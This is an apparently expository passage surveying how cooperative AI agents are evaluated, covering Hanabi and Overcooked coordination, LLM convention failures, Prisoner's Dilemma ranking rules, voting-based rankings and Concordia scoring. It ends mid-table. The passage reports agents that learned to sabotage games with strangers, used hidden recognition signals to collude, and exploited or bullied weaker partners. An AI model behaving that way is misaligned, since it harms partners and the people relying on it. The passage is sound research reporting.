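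Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In 20 comparisons on the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15, tied in two and lost in three. Both averages are higher than they would be under the usual rule, which gives a team zero if it loses all its lives. The researchers let those teams keep their points. Such games made up 45% of the games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of those with the self-play agent.

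The self-play agent in that experiment had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only by seed, so a high cross-play score did not guarantee success with people, possibly because the agents were too similar. Developers at different companies would write their own code even if they agreed on a training method.

Wolski and colleagues tested whether such differences matter for Other-Play in Yokai, another common-interest game. They created 22 implementations by varying details such as the learning rate schedule and the number of network layers, then discarded the 11 that performed poorly in self-play. In cross-play, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones. This supports testing agents with partners from the same implementation, which takes less work, but the evidence covers only one game and one training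 method, and the researchers wrote all the implementations themselves.

They also found that a few weak runs can distort a cross-play average. In one implementation, three of the eight agents were noticeably worse than the rest, and if every agent plays every other, those three take part in a large share of the games. In a similar case from Hu and colleagues, dropping the worst of 12 agents trained with Other-Play raised the group's average from 15.32 to 18.28. Publishing the score of every pair lets readers see whether a low average reflects a few bad agents or a general failure to coordinate.

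### Overcooked and human partners

Self-play produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games without ever playing a human in training. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why that success didn't carry over to cooperation with people. In a two-player zero-sum game, if an agent has prepared for a perfect opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In a common-interest game, a partner's mistake can hurt both players. In their example, the agent goes left because it expects its partner to choose the branch worth 8, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible result.

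The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a plate for a shared reward of 20. They recorded people playing together in five kitchens and trained two programs to imitate them, each on a separate half of the recordings. A learning agent trained with one imitator, and the other stood in for a human in the test.

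Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves but struggled to match even the simple imitator when paired with the human stand-in. In a long, narrow kitchen loop, self-play agents usually expected all traffic to go in one direction, so they kept colliding with partners who went the other way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited there while their partner filled the bottom one. The agent that had trained with an imitator adjusted to its partner much better in both kitchens.

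Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people each play with one of three types of agent. The agent that had trained with an imitator beat the self-play methods in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better of them in the other two. Its lead was smaller than it had been with the stand-in. The researchers guess that people learned an agent's habits and worked around them, which the stand-in couldn't do. If so, the self-play agents' scores with people were partly due to their partners adapting to them.

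Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied surroundings with varied partners, and reports better results than earlier methods in cross-play and with human stand-ins in the five original kitchens. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played one-minute games with several types of agent. Human-agent teams generally scored lower than teams of two agents, which the study attributes to differences in the participants' experience with the game.

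It is hard to measure progress since 2019 from these numbers because the studies score agents differently. Carroll and colleagues reported the reward earned in 400 steps, while the 2026 study with 40 people divided each score by the score of ordinary self-play agents in the same kitchen. A method can therefore score highest in one study while its performance on the others' tests remains unknown.

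### Language models

Evidence is mixed on whether language models cooperate more easily with unfamiliar partners, as might be expected since they have all learned from human writing. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested them at Hanabi with two to five players. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. When one Grok 3 Mini joined a team of o4-mini players, the score was between these two averages. The study presents this as preliminary evidence that language models don't suffer the collapse seen in earlier learning agents. However, their scores had less room to fall. Even when playing with their own copies, these models scored well below the 22 points that Hu and colleagues' best method reached in two-player cross-play.

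Failures are easier to see in simpler games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses one called Cat & Dog, in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal to Bob by switching a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't affect the score. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which lowers the score by 5, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, for 0.5 points.

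"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" each earn 10 if both players use the same convention. If Bob is equally likely to follow either one, the signal earns 0 on average. Removing the wall always earns 5, so it corresponds to the 0.9 lever.

Most of the models Hayler and colleagues tested didn't remove the wall reliably, and pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so it coordinated well with itself and would have scored highly in a self-play test. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog. Each model described its own convention as the natural one. In its reasoning as Alice, Gemini also described the choice as arbitrary before making it.

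Telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but once told this, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw. A partner couldn't identify the animal from a light that was always on, so the model couldn't have coordinated even with a copy of itself.

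Greater capability didn't reliably help either. The small Qwen3-14B found the safe strategy, but the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

Labels can add to the difficulty. In a variation on the lever game, one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another has a big red arrow pointing at it. Hayler and colleagues asked models to write a program for both players, then paired programs from different models. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would have worked if both models had followed it. In one version of a small card game, by contrast, the models independently matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order and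 scored almost perfectly. Agents that ignore labels would have had to take a safe, lower reward.

Hayler and colleagues' remedy is a short set of principles that all developers add to their agents' instructions. The main principle is to avoid any signal that an equivalent signal could replace. With these instructions, the models consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog. When the models chose their own moves, the failure rate fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Programs written by models improved in only two games. But in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played, the instructions led models to keep taking the safe option instead.

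Like Other-Play, this approach assumes that the developers agree on something before their agents meet. To check what happens without that agreement, a tester can pair agents that follow the principles with agents that were not given them.

### Training partners that learn sabotage

One way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners is to train it with many different ones, which requires a way to measure difference. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) gives a criterion based on results, under which two agents have compatible conventions if they do at least as well together as each does in self-play. Comparing actions isn't enough, because two cooks can walk different routes around the kitchen and still divide the work identically.

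Several methods therefore search for incompatible agents. They reward each new agent for a high self-play score and a low cross-play score with agents already in the collection. One of them, LIPO, trains all the agents at once, which can make training unstable. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) introduced CoMeDi, which adds one agent at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

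The search can reward sabotage as well as new conventions. An agent can get a low cross-play score by using the same convention as before and sabotaging the game whenever its partner is a stranger. It needs a way to identify strangers, so in Overcooked, a cook might put a plate in an odd place at the start, where a partner from the same training run would pick it up. If nobody does, the cook stops cooperating. Contestants in the Melting Pot contest designed such recognition signals by hand, but here training alone can produce them, even though sabotage hurts both players.

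Sarkar and colleagues measured the effect in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions, and both must move at every step. They earn a high reward for landing on the same position, while stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first agent they trained scored 1.37 out of 2 with a hand-written partner that tended to go right, but only 0.38 with one that tended to go left. A useful second agent would work well with the partner that tends to go left.

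When they trained the second agent only for high self-play and low cross-play, a player stepped off the line in 16% of its cross-play games. Their remedy, mixed-play, makes strangers harder to identify. Each training episode begins with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switches without notice at a random moment to ordinary self-play, where the agent is rewarded for every point. An agent that has just seen a stranger's move can no longer be confident that sabotage will be rewarded.

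| Weight on mixed-play | Self-play | Cross-play with first agent | Difference | Games with a step off the line | With the partner that goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | **2.01** | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 1.71 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | **2.00** | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0% | **1.38** |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 1.27 | 0% | 1.23 |

The difference column shows the self-play score minus the cross-play score, which is the quantity a search for incompatible agents maximizes if it weights the two equally. The saboteur has the largest difference, although it scores worst of the four with the partner that goes left. With a mixed-play weight of 0.5, the agent has a perfect self-play score and never steps off the line. Too much mixed-play is also harmful, since at a weight of 1 the new agent repeated the first agent's moves in 24% of games.

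Sarkar and colleagues then trained Overcooked agents with collections of partners and tested the agents with 25 people. In the kitchen loop, people averaged 3.68 with the agent whose training partners had learned with mixed-play, and 2.48 with the one whose partners had learned without it. They averaged 2.08 with an agent trained by plain self-play. So training with incompatible partners helped a little even when some of them may have been saboteurs, but most of the gain came with mixed-play. People also scored higher with the best agent than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25, though the evidence for this difference is not very strong ($p = 0.045$).

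Other researchers had also seen sabotage in Hanabi, where agents deliberately played unplayable cards to end a game with a stranger. They solved this by making the agent reinterpret its observations as if they came from self-play, but that works only where some information is hidden. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) takes a more general approach and requires each agent's policy to be the best reply to some possible partner. Stepping off the line can't meet that condition because no partner makes it worthwhile.

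A pool of training partners can be too narrow even if none of them sabotage. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked agent that had trained with partners who played in different ways but all made onion soup, because it scored highest. When a human player wanted to make tomato soup, the agent added onions anyway, and the mixed soup was worthless. The agent had never trained with a partner who wanted something other than the highest score.

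### The partner people prefer

People may also want something from a partner that the score doesn't measure. The best-known test of this uses a mixed-motive game, so it doesn't isolate the effect of partners as cleanly as the games above. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had 501 people play Coins, in which each player gets 1 for picking up any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2. (Two of the three studies added 2 to every payoff, so nobody could lose points.)

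The researchers trained a selfish agent and a prosocial one, which valued its partner's reward as well as its own. They also made a clumsy version of each by interfering with half of its moves. After playing with the agents, people rated how warm and competent each one seemed. In the first two studies, they also said which of two agents they preferred. In the third, they chose whether to play another round with the same agent or alone.

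People tended to prefer agents with which they had earned more, but their impressions of an agent's warmth and competence predicted their choices better. In the first study, a statistical model based on a participant's own score explained about 36% of the variation in preferences, and one based on these impressions explained about 44%. For the choice to play again, the figures were 10% and 24%. The impressions still helped predict people's choices after the researchers accounted for the score.

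People's preferences depended mostly on how warm an agent seemed. In the first two studies, people liked an agent less the more competent it seemed, and in the third, competence made no clear difference. They preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled selfish one, which makes sense because a clumsy rival takes fewer of their coins. People may have liked the prosocial agents partly because they were easy to exploit. One participant admitted to stealing coins from an agent "because it was easy" and feeling bad about it.

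The gap between agents' scores and people's preferences seems to carry over to common-interest games, though a dislike of competence may not, since a partner's skill can't be used against anyone in these games. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi, four games with one agent and four with another, without telling them which agents they were playing with. Their ratings tended to contradict an earlier assumption that people would naturally prefer agents that score higher in cross-play with agents trained by different methods.

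Participants gave some of the highest teamwork ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning, which makes an agent interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random. Such an agent can't build secret meanings into its hints, so a newcomer can probably follow them more easily. But participants played only four games before rating these agents. People who played with the same agent for months might come to value one that can develop shared conventions with them, which off-belief learning prevents.

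## Turning many games into one ranking

After choosing a definition, a welfare function and a set of partners, a tester still has to combine the results of many matches into one ranking. Different rules for doing this can produce different winners from the same matches.

### Total score and matches won

The reciprocating strategy described earlier, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, is usually called Tit for Tat. Suppose two Tit for Tat players and one constant defector play each other in ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. The Tit for Tat players always cooperate with each other and earn 30 each from their match. Against either of them, the defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Its partner earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 9.

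| | First match | Second match | Total score | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 | **39** | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 | **39** | 0 |
| Constant defector | 14 | 14 | 28 | **2** |

The Tit for Tat players have the highest total scores, but the defector wins the most matches. Tit for Tat can never win a match because it never defects more often than its partner.

Counting wins treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as a zero-sum game, since one player's win is always the other's loss. A player can then do as well by lowering its partner's score as by raising its own, and two cooperators who earn 30 points each get credit only for a draw.

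Ranking by total score doesn't always put the reciprocators ahead either. A single Tit for Tat player would have nobody to cooperate with and would finish behind the defectors. Two would finish ahead only if there were fewer than 12 defectors.

### Extortionate and generous strategies

Press and Dyson (2012), in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, discuss strategies that fix the relation between the two players' scores, whatever the partner does. An extortionate strategy enforces

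$$s - 1 = \chi\,(s' - 1)$$

where $s$ is its own average score per round, $s'$ is its partner's, and 1 is the payoff when both defect. If $\chi$ is 2, the extortioner gains twice as much over mutual defection as its partner does. Tit for Tat is the case where $\chi$ is 1. A generous strategy does the reverse and accepts the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation, which pays 3:

$$3 - s = \chi\,(3 - s')$$

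The two payoffs in a round never add up to less than 2 or more than 6. It follows that, over a long match, an extortioner can't finish behind its partner and a generous player can't finish ahead. With $\chi$ set to 2, the long-run scores per round are:

| Partner | Extortioner's score | Generous player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | **3.50** | 3.00 |
| Always defects | **1.00** | 0.78 |
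| Tit for Tat | 1.00 | **3.00** |
| The other of these two | **2.33** | 1.67 |
| Sum | 7.83 | **8.44** |

The extortioner wins two of its four matches and draws the others, while the generous player wins none. The generous player still has the higher total, but without the match against Tit for Tat, the extortioner would lead on that measure too. Rankings can therefore depend heavily on which agents are in the pool. Knight, Harper and colleagues point out in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) that most studies of these strategies have tested them in one particular collection of agents.

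The same reversal occurred in a real tournament that Stewart and Plotkin (2012) reported in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The generous strategy ZDGTFT-2 had a high score but few wins, while the extortionate EXTORT-2 had a low score but many wins. Freeman Dyson, replying to them, called this reversal the main result. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list ZDGTFT-2 among previous tournament winners.

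Rewarding wins can also change how people respond to extortion. In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, people limited extortion by refusing to cooperate fully. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortion persisted despite such refusals when players could earn a bonus for being more competitive.

### Sacrificing teammates

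A team can raise one entry's total by sacrificing the scores of others. In a 2004 tournament, a University of Southampton team entered strategies that could recognise each other, and some gave up points to help another entry from the team.

In the ideal version of this trick, the helper cooperates in every round while its teammate defects. The teammate gets 5 a round, more than either player would get if both cooperated, and the helper gets 0. If the ranking lists each entry separately, the favoured entry can finish first while the helpers finish at the bottom.

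Averaging over the whole team would remove the advantage, since the pair averages 2.5 each instead of the 3 each it could get by cooperating. The Melting Pot contest used such an average, per-capita return, which gave agents no credit for sacrificing one teammate for another unless the team gained overall, but still rewarded them for harming outsiders.

### Scoring by evolution

A tester can let successful strategies multiply over generations instead of adding up points once. In the simplest version, each strategy's share of the next generation is proportional to the points it earned. In the opening example, the defector earned 28 of the three players' 106 points, so its share of the population falls from a third to 26%. Tit for Tat's advantage then grows, because its players meet each other more often.

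The outcome still depends on the starting mix of strategies. In a large population playing the same ten-round matches, Tit for Tat spreads only if it makes up more than about 6% of the players at the start. Below that, the few Tit for Tat players meet too many defectors and die out.

An amateur online tournament used both methods of scoring. Its 21 different entries and one random player played each other in matches of 100 rounds. The winner on points mostly copied its partner's previous move but always defected in the last two rounds. It also won the evolutionary contest, which ran for 100 generations. The constant defector never lost a match, but it finished near the bottom on points and was extinct by the sixth generation.

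The organiser then added 11 strategies from a second group. The original winner fell to around 15th on points but still led after 100 generations. Weak opponents affect a points total throughout the tournament, but in an evolutionary contest they soon disappear, and the points earned from them stop mattering.

A longer run changed the winner again. By generation 600, only three strategies were left, and the original winner was the most common with 932 copies. By generation 1,000, a strategy that defected in the last three rounds had 1,374 copies, while the other two had 625 between them. It defected one round earlier than they did and so beat each of them 397 points to 390. This small advantage became decisive once the other opponents were gone.

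In most evolutionary models, a strategy spreads by earning more than the population's other members, which isn't the same as outscoring its current partner. Dyson concluded from Stewart and Plotkin's tournament that the strategy with the best outcome was the worst for evolution, and vice versa. That would be right if strategies spread by outscoring their partners.

Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, commenting on the same page, point out that a successful extortioner increasingly meets other extortioners. If each of two players insists on twice the other's gain, neither gains anything, and by the equation above both average 1, the payoff for mutual defection, while two generous players average 3.

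Later work supports this objection. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) argues that extortion can't be an outcome of evolution, though it can help cooperation emerge. Extortion does better when the two players belong to separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it, because extortioners then don't have to meet each other. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies could dominate evolving populations even though they forgive defectors.

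### Training for points

When a ranking rule is used as a training objective, it affects which strategies exist as well as how they rank. Harper and colleagues trained players to earn as many points as possible against a large collection of opponents. For most designs they used an evolutionary algorithm, which by default kept the 10 best of 40 candidates in each generation and filled the other places with altered versions of those 10.

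They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times. The 11 highest scorers were all strategies trained to score points. The best of them looked up each move in a table, based on the partner's first two moves and both players' last two. It averaged 2.955 points a round, just below the payoff for mutual cooperation, and won about 48 of its 175 matches.

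The constant defector won about 162 matches, and an extortionate strategy called ZD-Extort-4 won about 151. None of the 15 highest scorers was among the 15 strategies with the most wins.

The top-scoring strategies never defected first, although nobody had rewarded them for cooperating. They cooperated with each other throughout and quickly retaliated against players that defected. Harper and colleagues suggest that the training opponents may have encouraged this, since several of them retaliate harshly. By contrast, language models that trained against copies of themselves gradually became greedier in the same game.

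The rankings by points and by wins overlapped slightly when each move had a 5% chance of being reversed by accident. The highest scorer under these conditions was a strategy designed by people to distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones. A strategy called Spiteful Tit for Tat, which defects permanently after two defections in a row, came ninth on points and made the top 15 for wins. Its wins rose because accidental defections made it stop cooperating with partners that would otherwise have drawn with it.

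### Training to take over a population

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, used a different objective, fixation probability, which is the chance that a strategy takes over a whole population. They placed two strategies in a small population and ran a Moran process. At each step, all members play each other, one reproduces with a probability proportional to its score, and a randomly chosen member disappears. This continues until only one strategy is left.

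The strategies TF1, TF2 and TF3 were trained to maximise this probability when they made up half the population at the start. TF1 and TF2 developed recognition signals that nobody had programmed. TF1 cooperates twice and then defects. If its partner does the same, the two cooperate from then on unless the partner later defects. Each loses 2 points by signalling, because both defect in the third round.

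An unconditional cooperator fails TF1's test because it cooperates in the third round. Recognizing copies helped, much as it did in the Melting Pot contest, because each copy's success counted as the strategy's.

Knight and colleagues compared 164 strategies as invaders, where a single copy starts among others, and as resistors, where copies of the strategy fill all but one place at the start. The ranks below are for populations of 14. FSM 16, included for comparison, is one of the players trained to score tournament points.

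| Strategy | Who it cooperates with | Rank as invader | Rank as resistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSM 16 | Partners that don't defect first | **1** | Below 16 |
| TF1 | Its own kind, and one other strategy after about 20 rounds | 46 | **2** |
| TF2 | Its own kind, two strategies with similar signals, and occasionally a few others | 30 | 3 |
| TF3 | Any strategy, until it has defected a few times | 16 | 13 |

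A lone invader mostly meets other strategies, so it has to cooperate with them to score enough to reproduce. A resistor starts out among copies of itself, so it can defect against the newcomer and still do well. TF1 kept control of the population with a probability of 0.997, compared with 0.929 for a strategy with no advantage. The best resistor was the human-designed Collective Strategy, which cooperates with only one strategy besides itself.

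Knight and colleagues conclude that the objective caused the recognition signals. But TF3 was trained for the same kind of result and learned to cooperate broadly instead, so the objective doesn't always produce these signals. TF3 had a simpler design and was trained in a smaller population, with a 1% chance that a move would go wrong, and any of these differences might explain the result. Knight and colleagues suspect that signals become less reliable as errors increase, since one wrong move can make a player look like a stranger.

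Population size also affected the ranking. In a population of two, the process effectively measures which strategy usually outscores the other, and the constant defector ranked second. In populations of 14, it ranked 101st as an invader and 102nd as a resistor, and ZD-Extort-4 fell from 16th to 145th as an invader. Dyson's view that winning is good for evolution therefore holds fairly well in a population of two, but not in larger ones.

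### Ranking 25 algorithms in six ways

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, checked whether rankings hold up across many games. They paired 25 algorithms in the 144 types of two-player, two-move game and ranked them by six measures, including average score, worst-case score and success in an evolving population. Each measure produced three rankings, one each for games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds.

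The algorithms below include Bully, which tries to make its partner accept an unequal result; fictitious play, which chooses the best reply to the moves its partner has made so far; and M-Qubed, a reinforcement learner. Each cell lists the ranks at the three game lengths.

| Algorithm | Average score | Worst case | Evolving population |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | **1, 1, 1** | **1, 1, 1** | **1, 1, 1** |
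| Bully | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 13, 20 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Fictitious play | 2, 8, 14 | 2, 8, 16 | 3, 12, 15 |
| M-Qubed | 14, 20, 4 | 15, 19, 5 | 17, 19, 5 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 11, 14, 22 | 11, 16, 23 | 8, 8, 22 |
| Random moves | 24, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25 |

Bully's rank depended heavily on the measure. In the longest games it tied for first on average score but came 20th on worst-case score. For fictitious play, M-Qubed and generous Tit for Tat, game length affected rank much more than the measure did. M-Qubed needed thousands of rounds to learn, so a test of 100 rounds would not have shown its strengths.

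S++ came first in 15 of the 18 rankings and second in the other three. It keeps a collection of strategies and sets a target for its average payoff. It chooses a strategy whose predicted payoff meets the target, follows it for several rounds, and then adjusts the target according to the payoff it received.

S++'s consistent lead is strong evidence that it served its own interests well in these games, but weaker evidence of cooperation, because all six measures depend on what an algorithm earns for itself. S++ learned to cooperate with similar algorithms but exploited weaker ones. In Chicken, it first tried to bully a copy of itself and switched to fair play when that failed. It also taught another learning algorithm to accept being bullied.

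The rankings didn't fully predict how well S++ would do with people either. People and S++ cooperated about as often as people did with each other, but neither kind of pair cooperated consistently. Crandall and colleagues therefore created S#, a version that can exchange simple messages with its partner. In their final study of 66 participants, allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation both between people and between people and S#.

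### Elo and voting rules

In a suite with many different games, even a fixed measure leaves a choice about how to combine the results. Elo, which began as a rating system for chess players, predicts that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ with probability

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their ratings. After each match, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected.

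Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, recommend treating the problem as an election. The agents are the candidates, and each task is a voter that ranks them by their scores. Three of the voting rules they consider are:

- Copeland's rule gives an agent one point for every rival it beats on more tasks than it loses, and half a point for every tie.
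- Ranked Pairs sorts these head-to-head results by their margins. Starting with the largest, it accepts each result unless it contradicts those already accepted by completing a cycle.
- Maximal lotteries give each agent a probability instead of a place. If $M$ is the table of head-to-head margins, the rule chooses probabilities $p$ such that $p^{\top} M q \ge 0$ for every other set of probabilities $q$. No other lottery beats the chosen one on average.

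Suppose a tester runs three agents in nine scenarios: four bargaining games, three Prisoner's Dilemmas and two rounds of Clean Up. In the invented scores below, each agent gets the same score in every scenario of a given type.

| | Bargaining (4) | Prisoner's Dilemma (3) | Clean Up (2) | Average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | **9** | 2 | 50 | 15.8 | 0.52 |
| Agent B | 6 | **3** | 40 | 12.6 | **0.56** |
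| Agent C | 3 | 2.5 | **70** | **17.7** | 0.39 |

Agent C has the highest plain average, because Clean Up gives the largest rewards. If the tester rescales each game so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1, as the Melting Pot organisers did with their baselines, B comes first and C last.

Both averages hide a cycle in which A beats B in six of the nine scenarios, B beats C in seven, and C beats A in five. Copeland's rule therefore gives every agent one point. Ranked Pairs keeps B's win over C and A's win over B, then drops C's narrow win over A, so A comes first. The maximal lottery assigns probabilities of 5/9 to A, 3/9 to C and 1/9 to B. Elo depends only on total wins in a balanced tournament like this one, so it rates A and B equal, with ten wins each, and C lower, with seven.

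No rule can turn the cycle into a simple order without discarding a result. If the tester needs one agent to deploy, Ranked Pairs at least makes clear which result it discards. A tester who wants to understand the agents learns more from the cycle than from any of the winners, because the cycle shows that each agent has a type of game in which the others do better.

Elo can also mislead when there is no cycle. Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which one agent beats each of two rivals in three of five events, yet Elo gives it the same rating as one of them. Copies of an agent can distort the ratings too. In another example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the tournament, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

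Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries resist such copies, but Copeland's rule doesn't. All three put an agent first if it beats every rival head to head. A tester may also want an agent that wins on each of two sets of tasks to win when the sets are combined. No rule that always gives a definite result can guarantee the last two properties together, but maximal lotteries can because they assign probabilities.

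The choice of rule often matters less than these examples suggest. Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to eight learning agents in 54 Atari games, and the same agent came first under all nine. Only one agent moved relative to the others, ranging from second to fifth. The researchers also ranked 25 language models on eight tasks, and GPT-4 came first under every voting rule.

Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray them. Lanctot and colleagues used about 28,000 games between people to rank the players, then tried to predict the order of finish in 3,000 others. Copeland's voting rule made the fewest errors and did significantly better than Elo. Borda, a voting rule that gives points for each place, did significantly worse than Elo, so using a voting rule was not enough to improve the predictions.

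For cooperative intelligence, what counts as a vote matters more than the voting rule. If each match in the opening example counts as a vote for the player that scored more, the defector beats both of the others and all three voting rules rank it first. Using scenarios as voters avoids turning each match into a contest between partners, but the rules still use only the scores they are given. If those scores are focal returns, the attackers in the land-sharing example still win the vote.

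Votes also discard the size of a difference. This is useful when scores run in the hundreds in one game and in single points in another, but it makes a loss of one apple count as much as a collapse that leaves everyone hungry. A tester who cares about rare disasters therefore needs to report the worst results separately, because an agent that causes a disaster in one of every ten scenarios can still win the votes in the other nine.

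## Scoring language-model agents by acts, outcomes or wins

The ranking depends on what each game measures, whatever rule a tester uses to combine the results. Tests of language-model agents mostly measure how often agents take the cooperative action, how well off the players end up, or how often an agent wins.

These measures can rank the same outcomes differently, even in a small game. Suppose eight villagers have 10 coins each, and a flood will wash everything away unless at least four of them pay 4 coins towards a dam. If exactly four pay, the village keeps 64 coins. If all eight pay, it keeps 48, because the extra payments buy nothing. A score for cooperative acts is higher when all eight pay (100% against 50%), while a score for welfare is higher when only four do. If winning means finishing with the most coins, the four villagers who don't pay in the first case win.

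### The same agents under two scores

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game in which welfare is highest when half the population cooperates. Some agents were prompted to act for the group and others to act selfishly. When a large share had the group prompt, the agents cooperated more than was good for the group.

Training can also make the two scores diverge. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) optimised agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for a social objective. It measured social welfare and a form of cooperation specific to each game. The figures below are averages over three runs, before and after optimisation with the GEPA method.

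| Game | Measure of cooperation | Cooperation | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-pool resource | Efficient use of capacity | 0% → 64% | 67% → 92% |
| Stag Hunt | Best coordination for the state of the game | 83% → 100% | 53% → 60% |
| Threshold public goods | Contributions that exactly meet the target | 0% → 99% | 73% → 100% |
| Trust Game | Best policy for the state of the game | 13% → 100% | **94% → 60%** |

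In the first three games, the cooperation measure and group welfare led to the same conclusion. In the Trust Game, the cooperation measure rose to its maximum while group welfare fell by about a third. The share of runs in which the team succeeded rose only from 45.6% to 46.4%, so a tester wouldn't have detected the loss from it either.

The opposite happened in the public goods game with CREDIT, a second optimisation method. The team succeeded every time and welfare reached 96%, but contributions exactly met the target only 18% of the time. Presumably the agents often contributed slightly more than needed, which reduces welfare only a little. The 18% average is also a poor summary of the three runs, because their spread is what two runs at 0% and one at about 55% would produce.

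Agents' behavior also depends on whose success a training method rewards. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers let prompts evolve in a social dilemma. The agents ended up defecting when the researchers selected prompts by individual success, but stayed cooperative when they selected by group success.

### Concordia's protocol

The most developed score based on acts is the one Smith and colleagues designed for Concordia. It requires designers to sort the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones beforehand, a simplification the team borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling.

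The designers then write background players modelled on common human behaviour. Some are naive altruists, some act the same way whatever happens, and others cooperate only if their partners do. This is meant to ensure that an agent can do well only by finding mutual gains.

Each agent plays in both resident and visitor mode. Resident mode tests whether cooperation among copies survives contact with a few players who don't cooperate. In visitor mode, the agent has to notice how the others already cooperate and fit in. For a scenario $G$ and an agent with policy $\pi$, the score is based on a simple proportion:

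$$s(G,\pi) = \frac{\text{players using jointly cooperative strategies}}{\text{all players}}$$

Like the free rider in Clean Up, an agent can get credit for other players' efforts unless its own choice is decisive. Suppose it joins four workers who are deciding whether to strike. If the four will strike only if everyone does, the agent scores 1 for striking and 0 for going to work. If they will strike regardless, it still scores 0.8 for going to work.

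A tester who counts strikers doesn't have to compare the workers' utilities, but only because the designers have already decided what counts as cooperative. That decision is contestable in the strike, because the boss is also a character and has to pay the higher wages that benefit the workers. A designer who counted the boss as a party might classify the strike as collusion, as with the two firms that raised prices together. Few people will object to the designers' choice here, but the designers made it when they sorted the strategies, so data from the game can't correct it.

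### The 2024 contest

Smith and colleagues tested the protocol in their 2024 contest, which had 197 participants and in which 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that a team couldn't win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote only the code around the model. This code could give the model a memory, do calculations or check the model's choices. A program called the Game Master turned the agents' written intentions into events.

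| Substrate | Situation | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
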